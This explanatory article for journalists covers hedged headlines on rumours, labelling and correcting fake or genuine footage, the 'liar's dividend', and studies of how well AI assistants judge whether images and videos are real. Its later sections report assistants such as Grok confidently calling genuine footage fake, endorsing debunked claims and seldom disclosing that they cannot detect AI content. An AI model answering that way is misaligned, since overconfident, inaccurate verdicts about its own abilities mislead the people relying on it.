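| "Report", "reportedly" and similar | 29.2% |
| Quotation marks around the claim | 11.7% |
| "Say" and similar | 11.1% |
| A question | 10.4% |
| "Claim" and similar | 8.7% |

The stronger words "allege" and "rumor" each appeared in fewer than 5%. Some headlines hedged twice, such as "Report: Possible audio tape of Michael Brown shooting", leaving readers to work out whether the tape or the report is in doubt.

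In 213 articles, or 13%, the headline and the text treated the rumour differently. The most worrying combination was a headline that stated the rumour as fact above an article that hedged it. At least one outlet did this for 77 of the 113 rumours, or 68%. Because this figure counts rumours rather than headlines, a rumour that many outlets covered had more chances to be included.

Silverman checked how often outlets followed up on six rumours that had since turned out to be true or false. All ten outlets that had covered the Hewlett-Packard split followed up after the company confirmed the plan. Only two of ten followed up on a false story about Islamic State fighters caught crossing the Mexican border into the United States. Silverman puts the overall rate at slightly better than half, but the counts for the six stories add up to 49 of 80, or 61%. Part of the difference comes from the third-breast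 story, which 19 of 22 outlets followed up. That is 86%, but Silverman reports 71.4%.

Readers may never see the follow-up. BuzzFeed called the claim unverified in its first version of the third-breast story, which got more than 30,000 shares. It called the claim a hoax in two later versions, which got just over 5,000 shares between them. New York magazine's original story got more than 9,000 shares, and its version debunking the claim got 25.

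We can't tell from these figures how the whole industry behaved. Silverman found rumours partly by searching for words such as "unverified" and "rumor", and the coverage counted for each rumour leaves out outlets that ignored it. The study is also twelve years old. But the habits it describes are still easy to recognise, and a newsroom could repeat the count on its own archive in a few days.

### Do readers notice the hedge?

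Silverman knew of no research on which hedging words work best, and there is still very little. The closest evidence on headlines comes from the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who had people read made-up headlines linking someone to wrongdoing. Headlines that only raised the link as a question still made readers think worse of the person. Attributing an innuendo to the New York Times rather than the National Enquirer, a supermarket tabloid, made little difference. Headlines that denied the link also did harm, but the larger recent experiments on corrections suggest that result applies less widely. The finding about questions is a good reason for a newsroom not to ask "Was the port attacked?" when it doesn't know.

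Accurate text may not correct the impression left by a slanted headline. Silverman cites a 2014 study in which misleading headlines affected what people remembered or inferred from an article. The study didn't test hedged articles under confident headlines, so it is only indirect evidence about rumours.

TikTok ran a more direct test of the word "unverified". In 2021 it announced a banner warning viewers that a video had been "flagged for unverified content". It was meant for claims that fact-checkers could not settle. Anyone who then tried to share the video saw a prompt asking whether they were sure. In the company's tests, sharing fell by 24% and likes by 7%. People evidently notice a flag that interrupts them. But TikTok didn't report what viewers believed afterwards, and flagging unsettled claims will also slow the spread of some true ones.

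Research on statistics suggests that a newsroom is unlikely to lose much trust by listing the checks it has completed on a video, though editors sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will put readers off. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They gave people statistics, such as the number of unemployed, with or without a statement that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range lowered their trust only slightly. A vague statement that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more. Statistics are very different from video, so the experiments don't prove that a list of completed checks would keep more trust than "could not independently verify".

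A newsroom should also explain how it checked footage that it has verified. *As AI images flood the internet*, from Trusting News, reports that many newsrooms now add a line saying they have verified an image, but it points out that anyone online can claim this. A sentence on how they did it is harder to fake, and readers can check some of it themselves.

### Headlines for the port video

A poor headline for the port video would be "Is this the moment missiles hit the port? Shocking video shows huge blaze". The question suggests an attack without giving evidence, and "missiles" is a stronger claim than even the anonymous caption made. "Shows" implies that the video is authentic. The headline also omits that nobody knows who filmed it.

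Better headlines depend on what reporters have found:

| Evidence so far | Headline | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Unknown.** The buildings match the port. Nobody has traced the uploader, and the port authority has not replied. | No confirmation yet of port fire in anonymous video | A map of the port |
| **Probably fake.** Two ferries docked on schedule after the video appeared, and a worker at the port says there is no fire. | Port appears to be working normally; fire video is probably fake | A map of the ferries' routes |
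| **Confirmed fake.** A reporter has photographed the undamaged tanks, and an expert has found the original footage, without flames. | Port is undamaged and ships are loading; fire video is fake | The reporter's photograph |

The first headline replaces the question with a statement about the evidence. It leaves out the attack because even a genuine video of a fire might not show what caused it. "Anonymous" gives the main reason for doubt, and "yet" shows that the checking continues. Some people will still read "no confirmation" as "fake", so the opening sentence should mention that the location matches. The story should also say that the port authority "has not replied" rather than "failed to comment", which Reuters warns its staff can imply a judgement.

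In the second headline, "appears" describes the state of the port, for which the newsroom has some evidence. "Probably" expresses what the reporters think. Calling the video "unverified" would be accurate but would hide that the reporters now have good reason to doubt it. A detector flagging the video would not by itself justify this headline.

The third drops both hedges because they would suggest a doubt that no longer exists. It uses "fake" instead of "AI-generated" because a video of a real fire can also contain AI-made material. It gives the facts about the port before mentioning the video, following First Draft's advice to lead with accurate information instead of the falsehood. People who have seen the video can still tell the story is about it.

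The phone alert, web address and social media preview also have to match the headline. Software often creates these from the first draft and doesn't change them when an editor rewrites the headline, so a carefully worded story can circulate for days at an address ending in "port-missile-attack".

### Ways of showing a clip

For a known fake, a written description is usually enough, and the experiments on deepfake warnings give some reason to avoid replaying it. An unverified clip may deserve more. If it could be evidence of a real attack, viewers may be able to recognise the place or supply a second angle. A newsroom has several options:

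- **Describe it.** This works when the content is simple: "a 20-second video of flames behind two cranes". But readers who saw a similar video may not be sure it is the same one.
- **Use a marked still.** One frame lets people recognise the clip. The label should run across the middle of the picture, because anyone can crop a corner. It should also be specific: "FAKE", "UNVERIFIED" and "OLD VIDEO" mean different things.
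- **Play it with a label.** The label should stay on screen throughout, since people will cut out and repost a few seconds. A spoken warning before the clip disappears as soon as someone does that.
- **Embed the post.** An embed loads the original from the platform, so readers may add to its view count. The uploader can also delete it, and the newsroom's label sits outside the video. This is normally the worst choice for a fake.
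- **Link to it.** A link lets readers inspect the evidence but can send the uploader traffic and help the post in search results. Linking to an archived copy avoids the first problem. A "nofollow" tag, which asks search engines not to treat a link as an endorsement, reduces the second.

During Hurricane Sandy, Alexis Madrigal and colleagues at The Atlantic sorted viral storm photographs into real and fake and put the verdict inside each image. Silverman notes that this kept the verdict attached when people shared the pictures. First Draft encouraged newsrooms to put a clear visual label on manipulated images. Web editors should add the same label to the image's alt text, the description that screen readers speak aloud, because a blind reader may otherwise hear only a description such as "port on fire".

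If the port video is genuine, a link to it could lead the authorities to a witness, and a still might show a worker's face. Until reporters know more, they can crop the still and leave out the account's name.

Sometimes a post is news because of who shared it. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, AI-made pictures of him in handcuffs spread online, and President Trump posted a photograph of him in captivity. The New York Times explained to readers how it had handled Trump's photograph. In cases like this, a newsroom can show the whole post, with the account name and date visible, so that readers see it as a politician's post and don't mistake the picture for the newsroom's own.

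### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes need different rules because a "FAKE" label does little to reduce the harm. The victim suffers when strangers look at the image, whether or not they think it is real. A newsroom should not show the image, even blurred, or describe it in detail. It also should not name the victim without consent, because people will search for the name online. Naming the victim may be unavoidable if they are already famous and have spoken publicly.

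Naming the website or tool can create new victims by leading more people to use it. In June 2019 the technology site Motherboard reported on DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The coverage drew so many visitors that the app's servers went down. It also prompted widespread criticism, and the app's creator withdrew it from sale the next day, though copies continued to circulate.

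That makes a complete ban on naming tools too simple. Naming a large company whose product millions of people already use can pressure it to change, and adds little to what abusers know. With an obscure site, a reporter can usually describe in general terms how it works, leave its name out of the story, and give the name to the police, the site's payment provider or its web host.

Following the usual advice to save a copy first can be dangerous when the material is a sexual image of a child. In many countries possessing such images is a crime, even if they are AI-made, and journalists may have no exemption. A reporter who comes across one should get legal advice and report it through an official hotline, without downloading it or forwarding it to colleagues.

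### Correcting a picture after publication

On March 10, 2024, Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. She had not appeared at a public engagement since abdominal surgery in January, and rumours about her health were already spreading. AP, Reuters, AFP and Getty Images sent the picture to their customers, then withdrew it within hours after noticing signs of editing, such as a part of Princess Charlotte's sleeve that did not line up. The next day Catherine apologised and said that, like many amateur photographers, she sometimes experimented with editing. The palace declined to release the original.

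Agencies withdraw a picture by sending a "kill notice", which tells every customer to stop using it. They can't delete copies that newspapers have already downloaded, so the notice has to reach everyone who received the picture. AP sent its notice quickly and claimed no more than it knew, saying that the source appeared to have manipulated the image and that no replacement would follow.

But the short notices left the public to guess what someone had changed, and many people guessed that the whole scene was fake. The Conversation explains that the withdrawal meant only that the photograph broke the agencies' limits on editing, not that AI had made it. The sleeve showed that someone had edited the file, but it did not show that the princess and her children had never posed together. A fuller notice could have described the visible flaw and added that the agency had no evidence either way about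 the rest of the picture.

The agencies had also trusted the palace more than they would have trusted a stranger. AFP's global news director, Phil Chetwynd, later said that AFP no longer considered the palace a trusted source. A newsroom has good reason to expect a genuine picture from a familiar supplier, but somebody still has to check details such as the sleeves for signs of editing.

A newsroom that has shown the port video as real should replace the headline, remove or mark the video, and announce the correction everywhere it promoted the original. It shouldn't just add "Update" to the old headline. Silverman found a Dallas Morning News headline that began with that word but still described a patient with suspected Ebola after the patient turned out not to have it. The newsroom also shouldn't quietly delete the story, because people who saw it would never learn that it was wrong. The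 correction can be short: "On Tuesday we published a video that we said showed a fire at the port. The video is fake and there was no fire. We did not contact the person who posted it before publishing, and we should have."

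## What happens when real footage is called fake?

A newsroom that never airs a fake can still mislead people by casting doubt on genuine footage. The person on a genuine recording may call it fake to escape blame, and viewers or an AI assistant may mistake it for a fake.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) describes two ways to escape a true accusation. A liar can fabricate a recording that contradicts it, but someone may expose the forgery. The liar can also denounce the real recording as a deepfake, which requires no technical skill, only an audience that knows convincing fakes exist.

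Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get from being able to dismiss real footage as fake. They concluded that this dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because every warning also gives people an excuse to dismiss real footage. They expected people to use the excuse mostly against evidence they already wanted to reject. They also worried that news organisations would hold back real footage of disturbing events for fear that it would turn out to be fake.

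A denial should count for little as evidence that a recording is fake. Suppose people would call a recording of themselves fake 95% of the time when it is fake and 80% of the time when it is real. A denial then multiplies the odds that the recording is fake by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. A viewer who put the chance of a fake at 20% should now put it at 23%. If years of warnings had already raised that viewer's estimate to 50%, the denial would raise it to 54%, so in this example the warnings help someone lying about real footage far more than the denial does.

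### Do false denials work?

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report five experiments, run between February 2021 and November 2022, that tested whether politicians gain support by falsely claiming that a true story is misinformation. They showed 15,287 American adults a real embarrassing statement by one of four politicians. Most of the statements were offensive comments touching on race, ethnicity or gender. The politicians, named in the paper's supporting material, were Jesse Jackson, John Murtha, Tim James and Todd Akin, two Democrats and two Republicans who were no longer in office or running for it.

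Participants then saw either no response from the politician or one of two false claims that the researchers wrote. One appealed to uncertainty about what is true, as Syrian president Bashar al-Assad did when he dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". The other appealed to loyalty by blaming political opponents.

Two of the experiments presented the same statements either as text or as a short video. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

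| Claim | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, 2021 | +0.19 | No significant change |
| Uncertainty, 2022 | +0.24 | No significant change |
| Loyalty, 2021 | +0.15 | No significant change |
| Loyalty, 2022 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

Both claims worked against text. In the 2021 experiment, they cut the share of people who said they would not support the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people who favoured the opposing party became less hostile. Three of the four tests against video found no benefit. The exception came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when more people had heard of deepfakes and party loyalty may have been stronger.

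Part of the gap between text and video may come from the wording. To dismiss a video, the politician had to allege that someone had made a deepfake, but could dismiss a written report just by saying it was untrue.

Another experiment raises doubts about how much of the liar's dividend is due to AI. Politicians who claimed misinformation got 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised, but not significantly more than those who issued a plain denial. A politician may therefore gain about as much from saying "I never said that" as from saying "that's fake". Schiff and colleagues point out that awareness of fakes could also have made plain denials more effective, which their experiment couldn't test.

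Encouragingly for newsrooms, the politician's gain disappeared when a fact-check confirming the story followed the false claim. However, without the fact-check, the gain in that experiment was only 0.08 standard deviations, so there was little to remove.

### A newer test with video

Generators have improved greatly since 2022, so the reassuring results for video may be out of date. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a large effect in a German experiment from early 2024. The 182 participants watched a real video of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and imagined seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

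The two politicians scored higher on leadership ability after the deepfake claim (4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale) than after the apology (2.97 and 3.01). The claim also made participants more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

Grohmann and colleagues call this clear evidence of a liar's dividend for video, but the comparison with an apology makes the result hard to interpret. The apology acknowledged the misconduct, so it may have lowered the scores more than the lie raised them. Suspicion that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership scores. A third group that saw no response would have helped separate the two effects. The participants were mostly students and were judging foreign politicians they knew almost nothing about.

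More troublingly, viewers in the apology group rated the video 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" about manipulation, even though one of the politicians had, as far as they knew, just accepted that it was real. Many people may now doubt a real video even when nobody has called it fake.

### Who believes the denial?

A case in Sudan suggests that whether people believe a real recording is fake depends heavily on what they want to be true. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of his conversation with other political figures was AI-generated, though investigators found it authentic. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) examined 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement. About 91% expressed distrust of his claim and 2% accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce the recording's overlapping voices and inside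 jokes, while others cited Ardol's reputation.

Rumours that the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti had died were much more successful. Supporters of the army fighting his forces dismissed new footage of him as AI-made. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after the rumour. Mohamed reports that 47.4% of them disbelieved the video or were unsure about it.

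The most-liked replies to an unpopular politician are a poor sample of public opinion, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But the contrast fits Chesney and Citron's expectation that people would use the deepfake excuse selectively. Many Sudanese had reasons to hope Hemedti was dead, and few of those replying to Ardol seem to have wanted to defend him.

### Three real scenes dismissed as AI

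A video of someone throwing a black bag out of an upper window of the White House spread on September 1, 2025. Bennett (2025) reported for TIME that a White House official gave a statement the next day implying that the video was real and showed a contractor at work. Hours later, President Trump told reporters it was "probably AI-generated" and said the windows did not open. According to Newsday, Trump added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI". The incident was minor, but his remark plainly describes the liar's dividend. Reporters could answer the denial by printing the official's earlier statement beside it.

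In March 2026, social media users turned doubts about footage against the person in it, claiming that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that his March 12 press briefing was AI-generated. An apparently AI-made video had earlier shown a man resembling him lying on rubble. Users then circulated a frame from the briefing in which one of his hands seemed to have six fingers. PolitiFact found the claim about the fingers unfounded. According to BOOM, Grok, the AI assistant built into X, endorsed it even after fact-checkers had settled the matter.

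Netanyahu then appeared in a video ordering coffee. NDTV reported that Grok told a user it was "100% sure" the video was a deepfake. Each new video did little to persuade doubters because it came from the office they already accused of faking the last one. The café also posted photographs of the visit, the Free Press Journal reported. These were better evidence because they came from a separate source.

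The third case, which involved no politician, began with a fire that destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station in March 2026. Someone posted a real video of the fire on X with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. When a user asked Grok about the video, it replied that the video showed firefighters tackling a blaze in Tel Aviv. When another user asked about a real photograph of the Glasgow fire, Grok repeatedly replied that the picture was AI-generated.

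Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) explains how the British fact-checkers verified the footage. They matched the video to one that Vyro Media had posted and the BBC had also used. They geolocated the photograph to a street near the station and compared its details with other images and reports from the scene. Grok later said it had misidentified the video.

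Grok accepted a false caption about the fire and wrongly questioned a real photograph of it. Requiring more evidence before it accepted anything might have prevented the first error but not the second. Full Fact got both right by comparing each item with independent evidence. Because the video was miscaptioned, telling users only that it was real would have left them believing the fire was in Tel Aviv.

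### How much of what people question is true?

X users often tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true, which leaves a public record of what they were unsure about. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 of these requests from January and February 2026. They took a 10% random sample of replies that tagged Grok and contained phrases such as "is this true".

Excluding deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies left 29,294 questioned posts. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of these and judged 51.4% to be true. With mixed answers and refusals included, the shares were 40.0% true, 37.9% false, 20.0% mixed and 2.1% declined.

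Wack and Warren then checked the same posts for Community Notes, which X users write and rate, and which appear under posts judged misleading. Contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of the posts, but only 3.3% of the posts displayed one. Half of the displayed notes appeared more than 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, which typically answered in about a minute.

Contributors had also written 2,981 notes saying that a questioned post was not misleading. X displayed none of them, because its rules allow it to show only notes that call a post misleading. Yet on the questioned posts, raters marked the confirming notes helpful 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. X stopped assigning statuses to confirming notes for a time in 2022, saying raters often thought the post didn't need a note. It now says it plans to make them eligible for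 display.

Professional fact-checkers rarely publish confirmations either. Across 39 organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true". Fact-checkers choose which claims to check and have good reason to look for harmful falsehoods, so the low share doesn't mean their verdicts are biased. Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers, rated 73.7% of the claims it checked in the dataset true.

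The 51.4% needs some caution:

- **The verdicts are Grok's.** Wack and Warren had a model from the AI company Perplexity judge a sample of the posts. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Using Perplexity's judgements instead gives 50.2%, because the disagreements nearly cancel out. But two AI systems can share the same mistakes.
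- **Few requests were about footage.** Only about 5% of the answered requests concerned whether an image or video was authentic. The overall figure mostly describes written claims, so nobody should use it as the chance that a questioned video is real.
- **Some people weren't really asking.** An AI model classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, for instance because the user was mocking the poster. Counting only sincere requests raises the share judged true to 53.2%.

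Despite these limits, the study is good evidence that people question a lot of true material. The systems built to correct them mostly check for the opposite mistake, believing false material.

### Publishing confirmations

A newsroom that guards only against passing on fakes can still misinform people. Suppose it checks 100 clips that its audience has questioned, and half turn out to be genuine. If it publishes only the 50 debunkings, every article may be accurate, but regular readers will get the impression that questioned footage is nearly always fake. People who doubted the genuine clips will never learn from the newsroom that they were real.

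Confirming that footage is real is useful in itself. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 experimental articles which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. They also cite research in which confirmations strengthened belief in accurate information. In the headline experiments, "TRUE" stamps also cancelled the implied truth effect. General warnings, however, can deepen doubts about real footage.

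Confirming that footage is real usually takes more work than debunking a fake, and a newsroom that gets it wrong has vouched for a forgery. Publishing a confirmation can also spread the doubt it is meant to settle, so the tipping point matters here too. An article about the port video isn't justified when only three anonymous accounts have called it fake, but it is once the port authority's spokesperson calls it AI-generated on television.

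The newsroom should also state exactly what it has confirmed. Of the Community Notes displayed on posts that Grok judged true, 37.4% added context or disputed details without challenging the main claim. A bare "TRUE" on those posts could have made readers too confident, so Wack and Warren want platforms to test whether confirmations increase belief in accurate claims without increasing confidence in posts that mislead by leaving out context.

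A useful confirmation of the port video might read: "The video shows a fire at the port on Tuesday evening. A passenger on a ferry filmed the same flames from another angle, and we have examined both original files. We do not know what caused the fire."

The headline should be "Port fire video is genuine, second recording shows", and the spokesperson's denial can go further down with the evidence against it. "Port authority says fire video is AI" would be accurate, but it would give the denial more prominence than the evidence. "Video of port fire disputed" would be worse, because it presents the footage's authenticity as an open question after the newsroom has established that it is real. That gives the spokesperson most of what the denial was meant to achieve.

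## How well do AI assistants judge whether images and videos are real?

Many people now ask AI assistants whether a clip is real. These chatbots answer in their own words, often after searching the web. In the newest tests, most of the better assistants rarely called a genuine news photograph fake but accepted many fakes as real. Results for video are worse. In live use, assistants often gave the right answer only after a person had published a correction.

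### Pictures that have already circulated

In the best recent test, *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, from invented news scenes to small changes in real photographs, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They asked eight general-purpose AI models, the kind that assistants run on, to judge whether each image was real and briefly explain why.

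The table shows four of the eight. The last two columns are calculated using Bayes' rule, assuming that half of the incoming pictures are fake.

| Model | Fakes caught | Real photos called fake | Chance that a picture called fake is fake | Chance that a picture called real is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 1.6% | 97% | 29% |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 3.1% | 95% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 1.7% | 96% | 38% |
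| MiniMax M3 | 62% | 16.6% | 79% | 32% |

A picture that Gemini calls fake is almost certainly fake, but when it calls a picture real, the chance of a fake only falls from 50% to 29%, which is still far too high to justify publishing. MiniMax caught slightly more fakes but also flagged about ten times as many real photographs, so its "fake" verdicts are less reliable.

These models still did better than most dedicated detection software. The eight general-purpose models averaged 73% balanced accuracy, and the ten conventional detectors averaged 58%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real pictures accepted as real, so guessing scores 50%.

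The systems rarely detected small edits. For 20 of the edited pictures, the researchers had also found the original photograph. In 17 of those pairs, most of the 24 systems tested accepted both versions as real. In one case, someone had used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as evidence that they had cleared a fire hazard outside a shop. None of the systems could tell the edited picture from the original.

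Some of the models' success came from what surrounded the picture, which anyone trying to pass off a fake can crop out. For 126 images, Yu and colleagues had both the file as it circulated, often a screenshot of a post, and a version cropped to the picture alone. Cropping cut GPT-5.6 Sol's catch rate on these images from 62% to 34%, and Gemini's from 78% to 60%. GPT rejected a fabricated train picture because of the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the same picture as plausible news footage once the logo was gone.

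The test may understate what assistants can do, because the models couldn't search the web and the researchers turned their step-by-step reasoning off or kept it low. It may also overstate their ability, because the researchers included a fake only if someone had documented how it was made, so the picture or its debunking may have been in some models' training data.

### Why results on faces look better

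These numbers may seem surprisingly low to anyone who has read that AI now beats people at spotting AI images. That claim has good support for portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits from a set that 1,667 adults had judged in an earlier study. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties.

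The same model scored only 69% on the circulated pictures. The portraits were clean files with one face each, and the fake ones came from only two generators, in their July 2025 versions. Faces from newer generators are harder to detect. *Beyond Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 recognised 88% of AI faces from the generator Flux.2 Pro but 66% of those from Gemini 3. On average, the six models tested recognised only about half of the Gemini 3 faces.

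The portrait test also shows that some assistants make the opposite mistake and label real photographs as AI. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits but also labelled 22.7% of the real ones as AI. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model from the same company, did so for 68% of the real portraits. It therefore isn't safe to assume that assistants generally lean towards "real". A person who asks one of these models about a genuine photograph of a victim could easily get the answer that it is fake.

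### Video

Video tests have given worse results. Liang and colleagues also tested Gemini on the AI-made crisis videos that had misled their human reviewers. Gemini recognised only 34% of these as fake with one prompt and 30% with another, while accepting 75% and 79% of matching real videos. If half of the incoming videos are fake, a "fake" verdict with the first prompt raises the chance of a fake from 50% to 58%, and a "real" verdict lowers it to 47%, changes too small to sway a sensible editor. The researchers chose these fakes because they were convincing, so Gemini would presumably do better on average ones.

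In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three assistants for NewsGuard, using 20 Sora videos that illustrated false news claims. They removed the visible Sora logo with a free tool, then asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 38 of 40 attempts, ChatGPT in 37 and Gemini in 31. With the logo in place, Gemini made no errors, ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time and Grok failed 30%. Grok once described a clip as a segment from "Sora News", which does not exist.

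Those failure rates count refusals as failures, although declining to answer is much better than calling a fake video real. The test also included no real videos, so an assistant that called every video AI-generated would have scored perfectly. The models tested are now about a year old.

The assistants seldom disclosed their limits, which is a more lasting problem. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated, but ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests. Gemini disclosed its limits in 10% and Grok in 13%.

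### Does searching the web help?

An assistant that can search could in principle check a picture against outside evidence. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. Assistants had to judge whether the situation in a picture was factual, regardless of how the picture was made, so an AI image of a real event could count as supported. The test had 377 pictures of supported situations and 1,150 of false ones.

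| | GPT-5.5, by sight | GPT-5.5, with search | Gemini 3.7 Flash, by sight | Gemini 3.7 Flash, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True situations accepted | 80% | 84% | 72% | 84% |
| False situations rejected | 72% | 72% | 80% | 79% |
| Answers with sufficient evidence | 4% | 50% | 9% | 43% |

Search greatly improved the evidence in the answers, which matters because readers can check sources. It improved the verdicts much less, and for these two models the whole gain came from confirming true situations. This is probably because a search can find reports of a real event, but usually nobody reports that an event did not happen until a fact-checker investigates. By contrast, two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, became much better at rejecting false situations when they could search, but worse at accepting true ones.

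Manipulated videos are hard for AI assistants to judge even when they can search online. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 222 manipulated videos and let them look for related footage online. The best model, GPT-5.5, fully explained what was false in 43% of the videos. It found 99% of the false points when an editor had spliced in footage from elsewhere to exaggerate or play down an event, but between 11% and 17% when someone had used AI to swap a face or to insert a scene or object. The models often attributed the AI-made parts to ordinary editing, or stopped searching before they had explained the whole manipulation. The test included only videos that two leading models could not see through unaided, so these figures describe hard cases.

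Assistants with search do very well on written questions about the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reporting in six languages. The top four answered more than 90% correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. In a smaller follow-up without answer options, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points on average.

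The 90% measures how well the chatbots answered questions whose answers were all in published articles by a major broadcaster, not how well they check footage. An anonymous video of a burning port has no such article in its first hour. Even when the articles existed, failure to find the right source caused more than 70% of the chatbots' errors, and switching off search lowered their accuracy by 31 to 46 points. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, where the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Their accuracy on local stories in languages with little online coverage probably predicts how they would handle the port video better than the average does.

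### What happened on live news

The largest set of AI answers about a single fake comes from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. An AI-made video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, got 6.8 million views on X. Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times, and it replied 312 times. According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Another 3% accepted the damage as real but placed it at a different airport.

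Grok started citing the note within about a minute of its first known appearance and used it 67 times to call the video inauthentic. A few later replies still treated the video as real. The 31% comes from one video and an old version of Grok, so it isn't an error rate for assistants in general. But two people who asked about the same post, sometimes within the same minute, could get opposite answers.

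Two months later the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots on ten genuine photographs from news agencies and newspapers. The chatbots had to say whether each picture was real and give its location, date and photographer. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of 280 queries produced the correct location, date and photographer. That standard is strict, since a reader worried about a flood photograph rarely needs the photographer's name. More seriously, every chatbot called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and the worst, a version of ChatGPT, did so for six of the ten. The test used only ten pictures and no fakes, so it can't show whether the chatbots tend to call any picture fake or are just bad at telling real from fake.

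Full Fact has run the most realistic test of 2026. From February, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutrally worded question just before publishing each fact-check, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. They don't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

The list of errors is informative anyway. It has 33 entries from before the fact-checks came out, and several entries cover more than one assistant:

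- In 14, an assistant accepted an AI-made or edited picture or video as real. One was a fake picture of the broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight.
- In two, it took a video game or a television drama for war footage.
- In ten, it attached genuine footage to the wrong event, as with the Glasgow fire.
- In one, it called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated.
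- The other six concerned written claims or documents.

Full Fact mostly checks things that turn out to be false, so the assistants had few chances to reject something real. Finding only one such case doesn't show that this mistake is rare.

Publishing a fact-check often led assistants to correct their answers. All the assistants that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected themselves. But Full Fact lists five errors that persisted. For example, two Gemini models still said that an AI-made picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, was real. Grok also replaced one false claim about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, with another, that he was not the mayor.

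The companies objected to the method. OpenAI said Full Fact had used developer access rather than the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had pasted links to social media posts instead of uploading the files. The second objection has some merit, because a model that can't open a link may be guessing from the words of the question. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tested them there. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks were already online, so the result is weak evidence of what a user would have been told on the first day.

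Testing an assistant through developer access doesn't always make it look worse than the public version. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, covers more than 1.5 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant. In an early version of the paper, Grok models reached through developer access agreed with professional fact-checkers more often than the public Grok bot on X did.

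Wack and Warren later had three hired fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. The fact-checkers' low agreement means the posts were hard to rate, which limits how often anyone's verdict could match theirs. Grok looks almost as good as a professional on this measure, and that may be roughly right for ordinary written claims. But few requests to Grok concern footage, so a good overall score could hide poor results on it.

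### Answers that depend on someone else's checking

In several of these cases an assistant improved as soon as a human correction was online. The same thing happened during the 2026 war in Iran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted 560 Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site, by the April 8 ceasefire. The replies were in 17 languages, many more than Factnameh publishes in, so its work reached people who would never have visited the site.

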